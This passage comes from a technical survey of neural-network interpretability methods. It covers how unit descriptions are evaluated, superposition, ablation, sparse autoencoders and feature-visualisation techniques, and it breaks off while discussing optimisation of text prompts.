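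Generated inputs have a different weakness. Pictures of dogs generated to test the description "dog" may show that the unit fires for dogs, but they won't reveal whether it also fires for cats. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore warn that such tests favour overly narrow descriptions. They include MAIA's evaluation, whose metric is close to the mean activation difference, among these tests. The agent can still test pictures of cats itself, but only if it generates that hypothesis.

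Papers from 2026 use a mixture of tests, so it is hard to compare their scores:

- *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses a common detection test, in which a language model reads ten texts and picks out the five that activate the feature. The other five are random, and the score is accuracy.
- *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses 10 top examples and 15 random ones, and counts both kinds of error.
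- *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) computes F1 on positive examples kept aside for the test and random negative ones. Showing the describing model where the network's attention fell typically raised F1 by about 0.2 in early results.
- *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) samples texts from several levels of activation, as well as inactive ones. A language model has to predict each text's level from the description, and the score is the Spearman correlation between predicted and true levels.

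F1 passes the sanity checks, but it can still be misleading when the sample combines top-activating examples with random sentences. With 10 top examples and 15 random sentences, the description "stop" would have a perfect F1 about 87% of the time. Sampling several levels of activation should better expose narrow descriptions, because the description must also account for weak activations. The test also needs inputs that fit the description but might not activate the unit, to expose descriptions that are too broad.

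### An audit of high-scoring descriptions

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL units whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 in Bills and colleagues' test. To test precision, they had GPT-3.5 write 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put them in sentences, then checked whether these activated the unit. To test recall, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the unit and asked GPT-3.5 whether the passages fitted the description.

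The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. Descriptions paired with random units had an F1 of zero, so the original descriptions did contain information about their units. But a unit described as "days of the week" did not fire for Thursday, and fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

Huang and colleagues' test was stricter than the original claim in one respect, because it counted any activation above zero, whereas a score of 0.8 was only supposed to mean that a description accounted for most of the unit's top activations. They found a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and the original score, but they had chosen only descriptions with high scores, which limits how strong a correlation they could find. The precision result is harder to dismiss, because the unit didn't fire at all in about a third of the cases where it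 should have fired according to its description.

They also tested whether the network used the units as described. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is". If a group of units represents the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Across most tasks of this kind, units chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as random ones, while units whose activations correlated with the concept had much more effect. For numbers, units chosen by their descriptions did better than random ones, but far worse than those chosen by correlation. No single unit changed the network's behaviour in any task they tried.

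Some of the descriptions were also ambiguous. More than 30% of Bills and colleagues' descriptions contain "related to". It isn't clear whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food, or whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better. Mu and Andreas's formulas avoid this ambiguity, but only for concepts that somebody has labelled.

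### The same unit on different inputs

A description of a unit can fit every input in a collection and still fail elsewhere. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, examined the final layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, using 624,712 sentences from four collections. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated unit 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they were about characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

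To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues made sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that most strongly activated a unit, some contained those that most strongly activated a random direction in activation space, and some contained random sentences. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether it was random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from units, 82% of those from random directions and 14% of the random sets. Each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

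So the patterns were mostly real, but finding one didn't mean that the unit stood for it. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to BERT giving similar sentences similar activations. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often close to each other and share a topic. Each collection also occupies its own region of activation space, so the topic changes with the collection. Annotators added some error, and differed widely in how readily they saw patterns. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another found 40 patterns in 25 directions.

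Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each collection into five groups by a unit's activation and counted common words in each group. For about 1.6% of unit-word pairs, the word became steadily more common as activation rose in all four collections, or steadily rarer in all four, far more often than expected by chance. They conclude that such directions exist but are hard to identify from top sentences.

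Ramaswamy and colleagues found a similar problem with images. When they changed the image collection used for network dissection, a unit could get a different label. The label from one collection usually scored below 0.04 on the other, which suggests that the labels didn't differ simply because the unit responded to several things. The researchers also used each collection to find directions in activation space that separate images with a concept from images without it. For 32 concepts, the directions from both collections separated the images well, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

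The image collection also affected explanations of whole classes. With the ADE images, the concepts that best predicted when the network would answer "hockey arena" included grandstands, goals and ice rinks. With the Pascal images, the best predictors were playthings and roads.

Descriptions still depend on the data used to probe the network, even without a fixed list of concepts. When Oikarinen and Weng kept the same 20,000 words but ran an ImageNet network on Broden's images instead of ImageNet's, the average similarity between CLIP-Dissect's descriptions and the class names fell from 0.79 to 0.74. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using images that resemble the network's training data. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets, which is how they discovered that unit 221 wasn't simply a detector for questions about songs.

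## Is a single unit the right thing to interpret?

In a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, annotators found patterns along random directions in BERT's activation space about as often as in single units. Each unit is one axis of that space, and the value along any other direction is a weighted sum of several units' activations. If random sums were as meaningful as single units in every network, there would be little reason to describe units one at a time.

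### Rotating the axes

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had already concluded that image classifiers hold semantic information in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units. In a network trained on handwritten digits, they found the test images with the highest values for each of several units and random directions. The digits in each set shared a feature, such as a round stroke at the top, whether the set came from a unit or a random direction. They got the same result with AlexNet. They judged the similarity by eye and didn't score it.

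In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues tested the idea more strictly by replacing the units with random directions and counting how many matched a concept. If most directions match some concept, a unit matches one only because most directions would, and the count should stay about the same. If few directions do, training must have lined those few up with the units, and the count should fall.

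Bau et al. (2017) took the 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on Places and multiplied their activations at every image position by the same random rotation matrix. This gave 256 new values, each a weighted sum of all the old ones. They then ran network dissection on the new values as if each were a unit. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. Partial rotations removed fewer detectors, and the loss grew with the size of the rotation.

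A rotation doesn't remove any information, because the next layer can undo it before doing anything else. In the two-unit network from the first section, a 45-degree rotation replaces h1 and h2 with

```
r1 = (h1 − h2) / √2
r2 = (h1 + h2) / √2
```

For the input (3, 1), the activations change from (2, 0) to about (1.41, 1.41). The output, h1 + h2, equals √2 × r2, so it is still 2. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate even if the units of one match far more concepts than the other's.

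The rotation didn't make this small network harder to interpret, because r1 is proportional to the signed difference between the inputs and r2 to the absolute difference. So a rotation doesn't have to remove detectors, and their loss in AlexNet is evidence that training had lined up concepts with units in that layer, at least for the concepts in Broden.

The experiment doesn't show that units are the best directions to look at. A random direction in a space with 256 axes typically gives each unit a weight of about 1/16, positive or negative, so the experiment compared single units with mixtures of all 256. If a concept corresponded to the sum of two particular units, a random rotation would almost never find it. Bau and colleagues note that concepts often align with a combination of several units. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often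 than units.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers a reason why training might favour single units over other directions. A function such as max(0, z) acts on each unit separately, so rotating the sums before applying it would change the result. The paper calls axes with this special role a privileged basis. A transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, has no such function. This may be why units in BERT, a transformer, did no better than random directions.

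### Polysemantic units and superposition

Even in layers with a privileged basis, some units are hard to describe. Unit 55 in GoogLeNet's mixed4e layer responds to the faces of cats and foxes and to the bodies of cars. *Feature Visualization* found this by generating several different images that all activate the unit. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports a unit whose generated image was a cross between a yellow dog and a bathtub, whichever image the process started from.

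A unit that seems to respond to unrelated things might respond to a shared property that nobody has noticed. Mu and Andreas found units like that, but judged others polysemantic even after looking for a common theme. Elhage and colleagues say that units with one clear meaning seem rare in large language models.

Their explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with three colours and two units:

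| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The three directions are 120 degrees apart, the furthest apart that three directions in a plane can be. Neither unit stands for a colour. Unit 1 has the same value for green and blue, and unit 2 responds to both, with opposite signs.

To recover the colours, a later layer can multiply the two activations by each colour's direction, add up the results, and set negative totals to zero:

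| Colours present | Totals for red, green, blue | After removing negatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Red, green and blue | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one colour is present, the layer recovers it exactly. When two are present, it recovers the right colours at half their strength. When all three are present at full strength, their directions cancel and the activations are zero. Different mixtures can also produce the same activations. A dark red, with a third of the full amount of red and no green or blue, gives (1/3, 0), and so does a salmon pink with full red and two thirds each of green and blue.

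Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. If a colour never contains more than two of the three features, no two colours share the same activations. The simple calculation can still give a wrong answer. With full red and 0.3 of green, the total for green is −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2, so green seems to be absent.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would produce such an arrangement. They trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two hidden units and then reconstruct them. When every feature was always present, the network represented the two most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

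A version without the final max(0, z) never represented more features than it had hidden units. The function matters because it sets negative interference to zero without adding error, as it does for the −0.5s in the first row of the table. If a negative constant is added first, the function can remove small positive interference too.

Larger layers have room for far more features, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units. However, only a limited number of features can be active together. For a layer with d units and n features, Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that directions can be chosen so that the active features are identifiable in almost all random combinations of up to about d/log n features, and in every combination of up to about √d. With 10,000 units and 100,000 features, these limits would be about 870 and 100, ignoring constant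 factors. They assumed that each feature is either fully on or off, which excludes cases like the faint green above.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. It is less certain how well any of this describes real networks, and Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" what to generalise from their toy models. Polysemantic units don't prove superposition. If a network stored just red and blue in two units, along the diagonals (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both units would respond to both colours even though there are enough units for each colour to have its own.

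### Does the network need its interpretable units?

Researchers have also asked whether the units that people can name matter to a network's performance. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave each unit a score for class selectivity:

```
selectivity = (A − B) / (A + B)
```

Here A is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and B is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on its best class and 1 on the others scores 0.5, and a unit that fires for only one class scores 1.

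They then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's error on test images increased. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, selective units were no more important than others.

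Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or finding the inputs that activate them most, may be misleading. But when they removed units, they measured accuracy over all classes together. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* repeated the experiment and measured each class separately. Removing a "bed" unit from an AlexNet trained on Places lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 classes, a 23-point fall in one lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing a "waterfall" unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

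For more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Looking only at the worst-affected of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, but removing random directions did less damage by the same measure. Removing a more selective unit tended to do more damage to its worst-affected class, but less to overall accuracy. So Morcos and colleagues' result holds for average accuracy, but it does not follow that selective units are unimportant.

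The ski-resort experiment in the first section showed the same pattern for a group of 20 units. When Bau and colleagues kept only those 20 units in the layer, the network could still recognise ski resorts but hardly anything else, and its accuracy over all classes was 2.1%.

They also altered photographs imperceptibly to make the network misclassify them, for example by calling a ski resort a bedroom. Across 1,000 such images, the units whose activations changed most were those most important to the original class and to the wrong one. In the ski-resort example, units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and units for beds, heads and sofas became more active.

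Class selectivity is also a poor measure of whether a unit has a clear meaning. A unit that detects snow can help to recognise ski resorts, glaciers and igloos, which would give it a modest selectivity score, and Morcos and colleagues caution that they didn't measure selectivity for features. In VGG-16, the units among the four most important for many classes matched concepts most closely, and units important to one class or none matched them less closely. In AlexNet, however, units that matched a concept closely tended to matter less to overall accuracy, so the relationship may depend on the network or on how importance is measured.

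Generated pictures allow a more direct test, because people can see what disappears when units are switched off. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce realistic pictures from random numbers. For each type of object, they searched for a small set of units that erased the object when switched off and added it when switched on. In a network that generates conference rooms, switching off 20 of a layer's 512 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which 20 were chosen. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely vanished when their units were switched off. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms, perhaps because nearly every bedroom in the training photographs had one.

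They also looked at the ten images that most activated each unit and, in about ten minutes, picked out 20 units whose images had visible flaws. On pictures that strongly activated these units, switching the units off reduced the distance from real photographs, on a standard measure, from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired pictures to the originals 72.4% of the time. At least in this case, looking at the top images correctly predicted what removing the units would do.

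Ablation can't show whether a network had to develop such units in the first place. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that removing a unit tests only what an already trained network relies on. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment in which Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training. They found that networks don't need to learn class selectivity and that it can even impair them. A network can therefore depend heavily on its bed unit even though another network, trained differently, would recognise bedrooms without one.

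### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions that don't line up with units, researchers need a way to find those directions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that dimensionality reduction methods can often find combinations of units that encode a single feature. These methods normally return no more directions than there are units, which is too few if the layer uses superposition. A sparse autoencoder can learn many more directions than there are units.

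A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of one layer, while the original network's weights stay fixed. For activations a, a common version computes

```
f = max(0, E a + c)
â = D f + b
training loss = |a − â|² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)
```

The first line turns the activations into a longer list of entries, f. The second rebuilds the activations by adding up the columns of D, each multiplied by its entry in f. These columns are the learned directions, which together form the dictionary. The loss penalises rebuilding errors and large entries, so training tends to make most entries zero. A larger λ makes more entries zero but the rebuilding less accurate. Some versions instead keep only a fixed number of the largest entries and set the rest to zero.

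In the colour example, a successful dictionary would contain the directions for red, green and blue. If the autoencoder also used these directions to compute its entries, pure red would give the entries 1, 0, 0 and a perfect reconstruction. An equal mixture of red and green would give 0.5, 0.5, 0 and a reconstruction with half the original strength.

Network dissection can then treat each entry as a unit. In a convolutional network, an entry has a value at every position of an image, so it has an activation map to score. Feature visualisation changes an image to raise the entry's value instead of a unit's activation. The tests of written descriptions also apply to entries. To ablate an entry, researchers subtract its value times its direction from the activations. This leaves the other features in place, whereas setting a polysemantic unit to zero removes part of everything the unit responds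 to.

The directions still depend on choices made in training. Suppose that red and green often appear together in equal amounts. Their directions add up to (0.5, 0.87), which has a length of 1 and could be a dictionary entry, "yellow". Rebuilding the mixture from red and green adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the sparsity penalty, but rebuilding it from yellow adds 1. A larger dictionary could therefore include yellow even though the network stored only red and green. The dictionary also has a fixed size, so it can leave out concepts that the network does store. The reconstruction error doesn't show whether the network itself uses the learned directions.

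Evidence on the practical value of sparse autoencoders is mixed. In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that includes tests of steering language models by changing their activations, simple baselines outperformed them. By June 2026, a reply titled *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders Can Outperform Simple Baselines* had disputed this. Training sparse autoencoders can also take a lot of computation. Gemma Scope, a large public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, took over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3.

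A feature may not be a single direction. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite work from 2025 and 2026 that found interpretable features with more complicated shapes, although they say that sparse methods can still pick out local structure in them. A feature that runs in a cycle, such as the time of day, would need at least two directions, and a dictionary might split it into separate entries for morning, afternoon and night. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* points out that the same direction can also have different effects at different strengths, because scaling a layer's activations can switch units in later layers on or off.

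## How does feature visualisation make its images?

Feature visualisation still relies on activation maximisation, which Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009. The target can be a unit, an entry in a sparse autoencoder or any other direction in activation space. Most later work tries to stop the method from producing images that strongly activate the target but look like noise to a person.

### Gradient ascent on the input

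If f(x) is the activation for an image x, each step computes

```
x ← x + η × (gradient of f with respect to x)
```

For each pixel, the gradient gives how fast the activation rises as the pixel's value increases, and η sets the size of the step. Training uses nearly the same calculation, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) note in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, but feature visualisation changes the image instead of the weights.

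The first hidden unit of the small network from the first section computes max(0, x1 − x2). At the input (3, 1), its gradient is (1, −1). A step with η = 0.1 moves the input to (3.1, 0.9) and raises the activation from 2 to 2.2. More steps would keep raising it without limit, so the input needs some limit on its size. At (1, 4), the unit is inactive and the gradient is zero, so the ascent can't start.

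For a linear unit, whose activation is w·x, the input of length one that produces the highest activation is w scaled to length one. This is because w·x equals the length of w times the cosine of the angle between w and x, which is largest when the angle is zero. If w = (3, 4), the best input is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is 5. This is why Erhan and colleagues' images of first-layer units showed only the weights.

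Now suppose a unit takes the larger of w1·x and w2·x, with w1 = (1, 0) and w2 = (0, 0.9), so it responds to either of two patterns. The best input is (1, 0), which gives an activation of 1 and contains none of the second pattern. If the ascent starts at (0.28, 0.96), where the second pattern is stronger, it ends at (0, 1) with an activation of 0.9. An equal mixture of the two reaches only 0.71. Each run therefore produces an image of one pattern, with no sign that the unit also responds to another.

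*Feature Visualization* deals with this by optimising several images together and adding a term that rewards them for being different. For each image, it computes a matrix G that records which channels in a layer fire together:

```
G[i, j] = sum over positions of (activation of channel i × activation of channel j)

diversity = − sum over images a, sum over images b ≠ a of
              vec(Ga) · vec(Gb) / (|vec(Ga)| × |vec(Gb)|)
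```

Here vec flattens a matrix into a vector, so the fraction is the cosine similarity between two images' matrices. G doesn't record where in the image the channels activate, so moving a pattern sideways doesn't count as a difference.

In the two-pattern example, a simpler diversity term that compares the images directly is enough. The sum counts each pair twice, so with a weight of 0.1, two copies of the first pattern score 1 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.8. One image of each pattern scores higher, at 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The term would also push the images slightly further apart than the patterns are.

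Similarly, in real networks, making the images differ can add unrelated details such as eyes, but it can also correct a wrong guess about what a unit detects. Judging from a single image, one GoogLeNet unit seemed to detect the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. Some of the diverse images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit detected fur texture instead, and the photographs that activated it included a spoon with a similar texture and colour. The same technique revealed the mixture of cats, foxes and cars in unit 55.

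### What to maximise

*Feature Visualization* lists five objectives:

| Objective | Quantity to raise |
| --- | --- |
| Neuron | One channel's activation at one position |
| Channel | One channel's activations at all positions |
| Layer | The squares of all activations in a layer |
| Class logit | The network's score for a class |
| Class probability | The probability that the network computes from all the scores |

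The channel objective rewards a pattern wherever it appears, so it tends to fill the image with copies of it. The layer objective, known as DeepDream, exaggerates whatever already activates the layer. Researchers can also add objectives together. In the article, combining a "black and white" unit with a "mosaic" unit produced a black and white mosaic.

Maximising a class's logit usually gives a better image of the class than maximising its probability. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total. If two classes have logits of 5 and 4, the first has a probability of 73%. Lowering the second logit to 0 raises that to 99%, even though the image contains no more evidence for the first class. The standard explanation is that maximising the probability can therefore suppress the other classes instead of adding evidence for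 the chosen one, but the article also suggests that optimising through the softmax may just be harder.

### Why the images fill with noise

Without further constraints, gradient ascent produces high-frequency patterns, which change sharply from one pixel to the next. With enough steps, some of what the unit really detects also tends to appear, but these patterns still dominate the image.

One reason is that tiny changes add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the gradient for each is 0.01 or −0.01, moving every value by 0.01 in the right direction raises the activation by about 15, and a person would barely see the change. The gradient's signs can flip from pixel to pixel, so these changes can form patterns unlike those in photographs, where neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Adversarial examples, like the altered ski-resort photographs in the previous section,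 exploit the same sensitivity. Fel, Boissin and colleagues note in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) that these patterns appear less often in networks that resist adversarial examples.

The architecture contributes too, because many convolutional layers skip positions as they move their filters across the image. If a filter is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel falls under two filter positions and the pixels between fall under one. With equal weights, every second pixel gets twice the gradient. When this happens both across and down the image, it produces a checkerboard. *Feature Visualization* presents these skipped positions and pooling layers, which summarise neighbouring positions, as an important part of the cause, but not as a full explanation.

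### Remedies, from weak to strong

**Frequency penalties** discourage differences between neighbouring pixels by changing the objective to f(x) − λR(x), where R measures those differences. If R adds up the squared differences, a row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a penalty of 3, and a row with values 0, 0, 1, 1 has a penalty of 1. The second row is a clean edge but is still penalised, so this method suppresses real edges along with noise. Blurring the image at every step has much the same effect. A bilateral filter, which blurs while preserving edges, works slightly better.

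**Random transformations** shift, rotate or rescale the image before each step. This favours features such as an eye, which survive a one-pixel shift, over patterns that depend on exact pixel positions. Small transformations help a great deal, but they also lower the score being maximised. When Fel and colleagues removed them from the 2017 method on a vision transformer, the average class logit rose from 3.22 to 12.4, but the images became less like photographs. Transformations could also hide a unit's sensitivity to an exact angle or size.

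**Learned priors** use a model of what photographs look like. For example, researchers can train a GAN on photographs, then optimise its input numbers instead of the image's pixels. This gives the most photorealistic results, but if a picture of a boat includes water, the water may come from the GAN rather than the network under study.

The most extreme way to keep the images realistic is to use real examples from the dataset. These also show the variety of images that activate a unit, including those that activate it only weakly, which optimisation normally doesn't. But if every boat in the dataset is on water, you can't tell from the photographs whether the unit responds to the boat or the water. An optimised image might show which, because it needs to contain only what raises the activation.

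### Optimising waves instead of pixels

*Feature Visualization* got much of its image quality from running the ascent on the amounts of different waves in the image instead of on pixel values. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones that alternate at every pixel, and the Fourier transform computes how much of each wave the image contains. Photographs contain far more of the broad waves, so the article scaled the amounts to give all frequencies equal energy.

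For a single wave, let c be its amount in the image, s its typical strength in photographs and z the number that the computer adjusts:

```
c = s × z
change in c = η × s² × (gradient of f with respect to c)
```

One factor of s comes from the gradient and the other from turning z back into c. If s is 10 for a broad wave and 1 for a fine one, equal gradients change the broad wave 100 times as much. The ratio is closer to 10 with Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts the step size for each number separately.

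Colours need a similar correction because red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together. The article measured the correlations between these values in the training images and switched to colour coordinates that are uncorrelated.

Changing coordinates in this way doesn't alter which image has the highest activation, but it does affect which local peak the ascent reaches. Fine waves can still build up if the gradient keeps pointing towards them. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, so the new coordinates may simply speed up the ascent. But they also seemed to reduce noise when every other method of reducing it was switched off, which suggests that they favour smoother images.

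The published recipe runs for 2,560 steps with Adam at a learning rate of 0.05. Each step applies these transformations in order:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, chosen at random.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding.

### From single units to whole layers

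An image of one unit reveals little about which units are active together. In *Activation Atlas*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) instead visualised millions of activations from an image classifier. They used feature inversion, which searches for an image that reproduces a given set of activations rather than one that maximises a single activation.

Carter and colleagues arranged the results by reducing the activations to positions on a flat map and averaging those within each cell of a grid. Each cell shows an image for its average, labelled with the class that the average most supports according to a linear approximation of its effect on the logits. Larger cells contain more activations. The map of GoogLeNet has recognisable regions for electronics, buildings, food, animal ears, plants and watery backgrounds. The cells average activations on real images, so the map can't include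 combinations that those images never produced.

### Deeper networks and more natural images

The 2017 recipe works poorly on many later architectures. Fel and colleagues used it to make images for every class of a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and processes them as tokens. On average, the images contained much more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs. They didn't see this problem with older networks such as VGG.

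MACO splits each wave in the image into its magnitude (how strong it is) and its phase (where its peaks fall). It fixes every magnitude at the average for natural images and optimises only the phases. Noise can't build up because the amount of each fine wave never changes. This also suits human vision, since people recognise objects mainly from phase. MACO needs only 256 steps and two kinds of transformation, random crops and added noise. It also averages the gradients over the run to find the parts of the image that mattered most, and makes the rest transparent.

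Fel and colleagues tested 500 class images from each of three networks by showing them to six other classifiers. For the vision transformer, the other classifiers recognised 48% to 84% of MACO's images, compared with 25% to 62% for the 2017 method. Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones, improved less, from 257.81 to 241.68. Fel and colleagues caution that a realistic image isn't necessarily a good explanation. If a network relies on unnatural fine texture, an image with the frequencies of an ordinary photograph may not show it.

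*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises an image so that its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images, instead of maximising an activation. To visualise a class, it uses random photographs of that class as references, and to visualise a hidden unit, it uses the image patches that activate the unit most.

VITAL compares two distributions by sorting their values and matching them in order. Suppose a channel's activations at three positions are 5, 0 and 9 in the generated image, and 1, 2 and 4 in the reference. Matching smallest to smallest and largest to largest gives targets of 2, 1 and 4, and a mean squared error of (9 + 1 + 25)/3, or about 11.7. To reduce this error, the image has to change so that the channel fires less strongly overall. This discourages repeated copies of a pattern, which would produce too many high activations.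 For hidden units, VITAL also weights activations by their estimated relevance to the unit, so that grass behind an animal counts for less than the animal's ear.

Görgün and colleagues measured how often the original network and CLIP each recognised the intended class. They included DeepInversion, an earlier method for visualising classes that also uses statistics of a network's features.

| Network | Method | Recognised by the network | Recognised by CLIP |
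| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 2017 Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| ResNet-50 | MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| ResNet-50 | DeepInversion | 100.0% | 29.9% |
| ResNet-50 | VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| ViT-L-16 | 2017 Fourier method | 25.3% | 1.7% |
| ViT-L-16 | MACO | 44.3% | 3.9% |
| ViT-L-16 | VITAL | 99.8% | 68.2% |

The gain is large, but VITAL has the advantage of starting with real photographs of the class. In the ViT-L-16 comparison, CLIP recognised only 64.8% of the ImageNet photographs, a smaller share than of VITAL's images. Images therefore seem to score well for being clear, typical pictures of the class, which isn't the same as showing what the network responds to. Because VITAL uses reference images, it is also closer to dataset examples than MACO is, and could inherit their misleading correlations. VITAL takes about 40 seconds to make an image for a class and two to three minutes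 for a hidden unit, while MACO takes 23 to 28 seconds.

A method from May 2026 produces a range of images rather than a single best one. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that an image with the highest possible activation may be far from anything typical. They start with the distribution of natural images, p(x), and make an image more likely the more it activates the feature:

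```
q(x) is proportional to p(x) × exp(β × s(x))
```

Here s(x) is the activation and β sets how heavily it is weighted. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one is closest to that of natural images in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose 90% of natural images have an activation of 0, 9% have 2 and 1% have 5. With β = 1, the shares become about 30%, 22% and 49%. A larger β gives the most strongly activating images an even larger share, and pure maximisation would show only those.

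The method, EnergyDPS, draws images from q using a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture by removing the noise step by step. At each step, it also nudges the picture in the direction that raises the feature's activation. Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested it on 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision model. The features came from a transcoder, a sparse model trained to predict a layer's output from its input. EnergyDPS and MACO reached similar activations (16.20 and 16.51), but EnergyDPS scored higher on an automatic measure of image quality (0.58 against 0.42).

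Using a diffusion model brings back the main problem with learned priors, which is that some of what appears in the picture may come from the diffusion model. A better-looking image therefore does not necessarily give a more correct explanation. Zhou, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior can miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. The method is also slower and needs more memory than direct optimisation.

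### Sparse autoencoder directions

To visualise an entry in a sparse autoencoder, researchers follow its gradient back through the autoencoder and the network to the pixels. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) did this for a ResNet-18 entry associated with golf balls. Circular shapes emerged from the noise, followed by the dimpled texture of a golf ball.

Whether this is better than visualising units seems to depend on the architecture. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, found the six units that contributed most to a classifier's prediction and used MACO to make one image that activates them all. They then did the same with six autoencoder entries, and tested whether the images preserved the information behind the original prediction. Top-1 accuracy was:

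| Network | Images from units | Images from autoencoder entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 92% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 79% | 48% |
| ViT | 11% | 99% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 8% | 89% |

The autoencoder made the images worse for all three convolutional networks and far better for both transformers. Yamauchi and colleagues attribute this difference to transformers mixing features more. The result also fits the idea that units in a transformer's residual stream have no special role. But the test used six entries at once, so it doesn't show that any single entry has a clear meaning.

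### Why text is harder

Unlike a pixel, which can be made slightly brighter, a token can only be replaced with a different token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 12-token prompt has about 600,000 possible single replacements, and there are more than 10^56 possible prompts of that length.

Language models convert each token into a vector, called an embedding, and gradient ascent works on those vectors, but the optimised vectors usually don't correspond to real tokens. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) describes earlier attempts on BERT in which replacing each vector with the nearest token could leave the activation low.

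They instead adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a search method other researchers had developed to find prompts that trigger objectionable output. It uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible token replacement would raise the activation, shortlists the most promising replacements, tries some of them and keeps the best result. Trying them is necessary because the gradient only predicts the effect of small changes, and replacing a token is a large change.

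A prompt that does nothing but maximise an activation is usually gibberish. Thompson and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for improbable text:

```
score = activation − λ × (average of −log p(token | earlier tokens))
```

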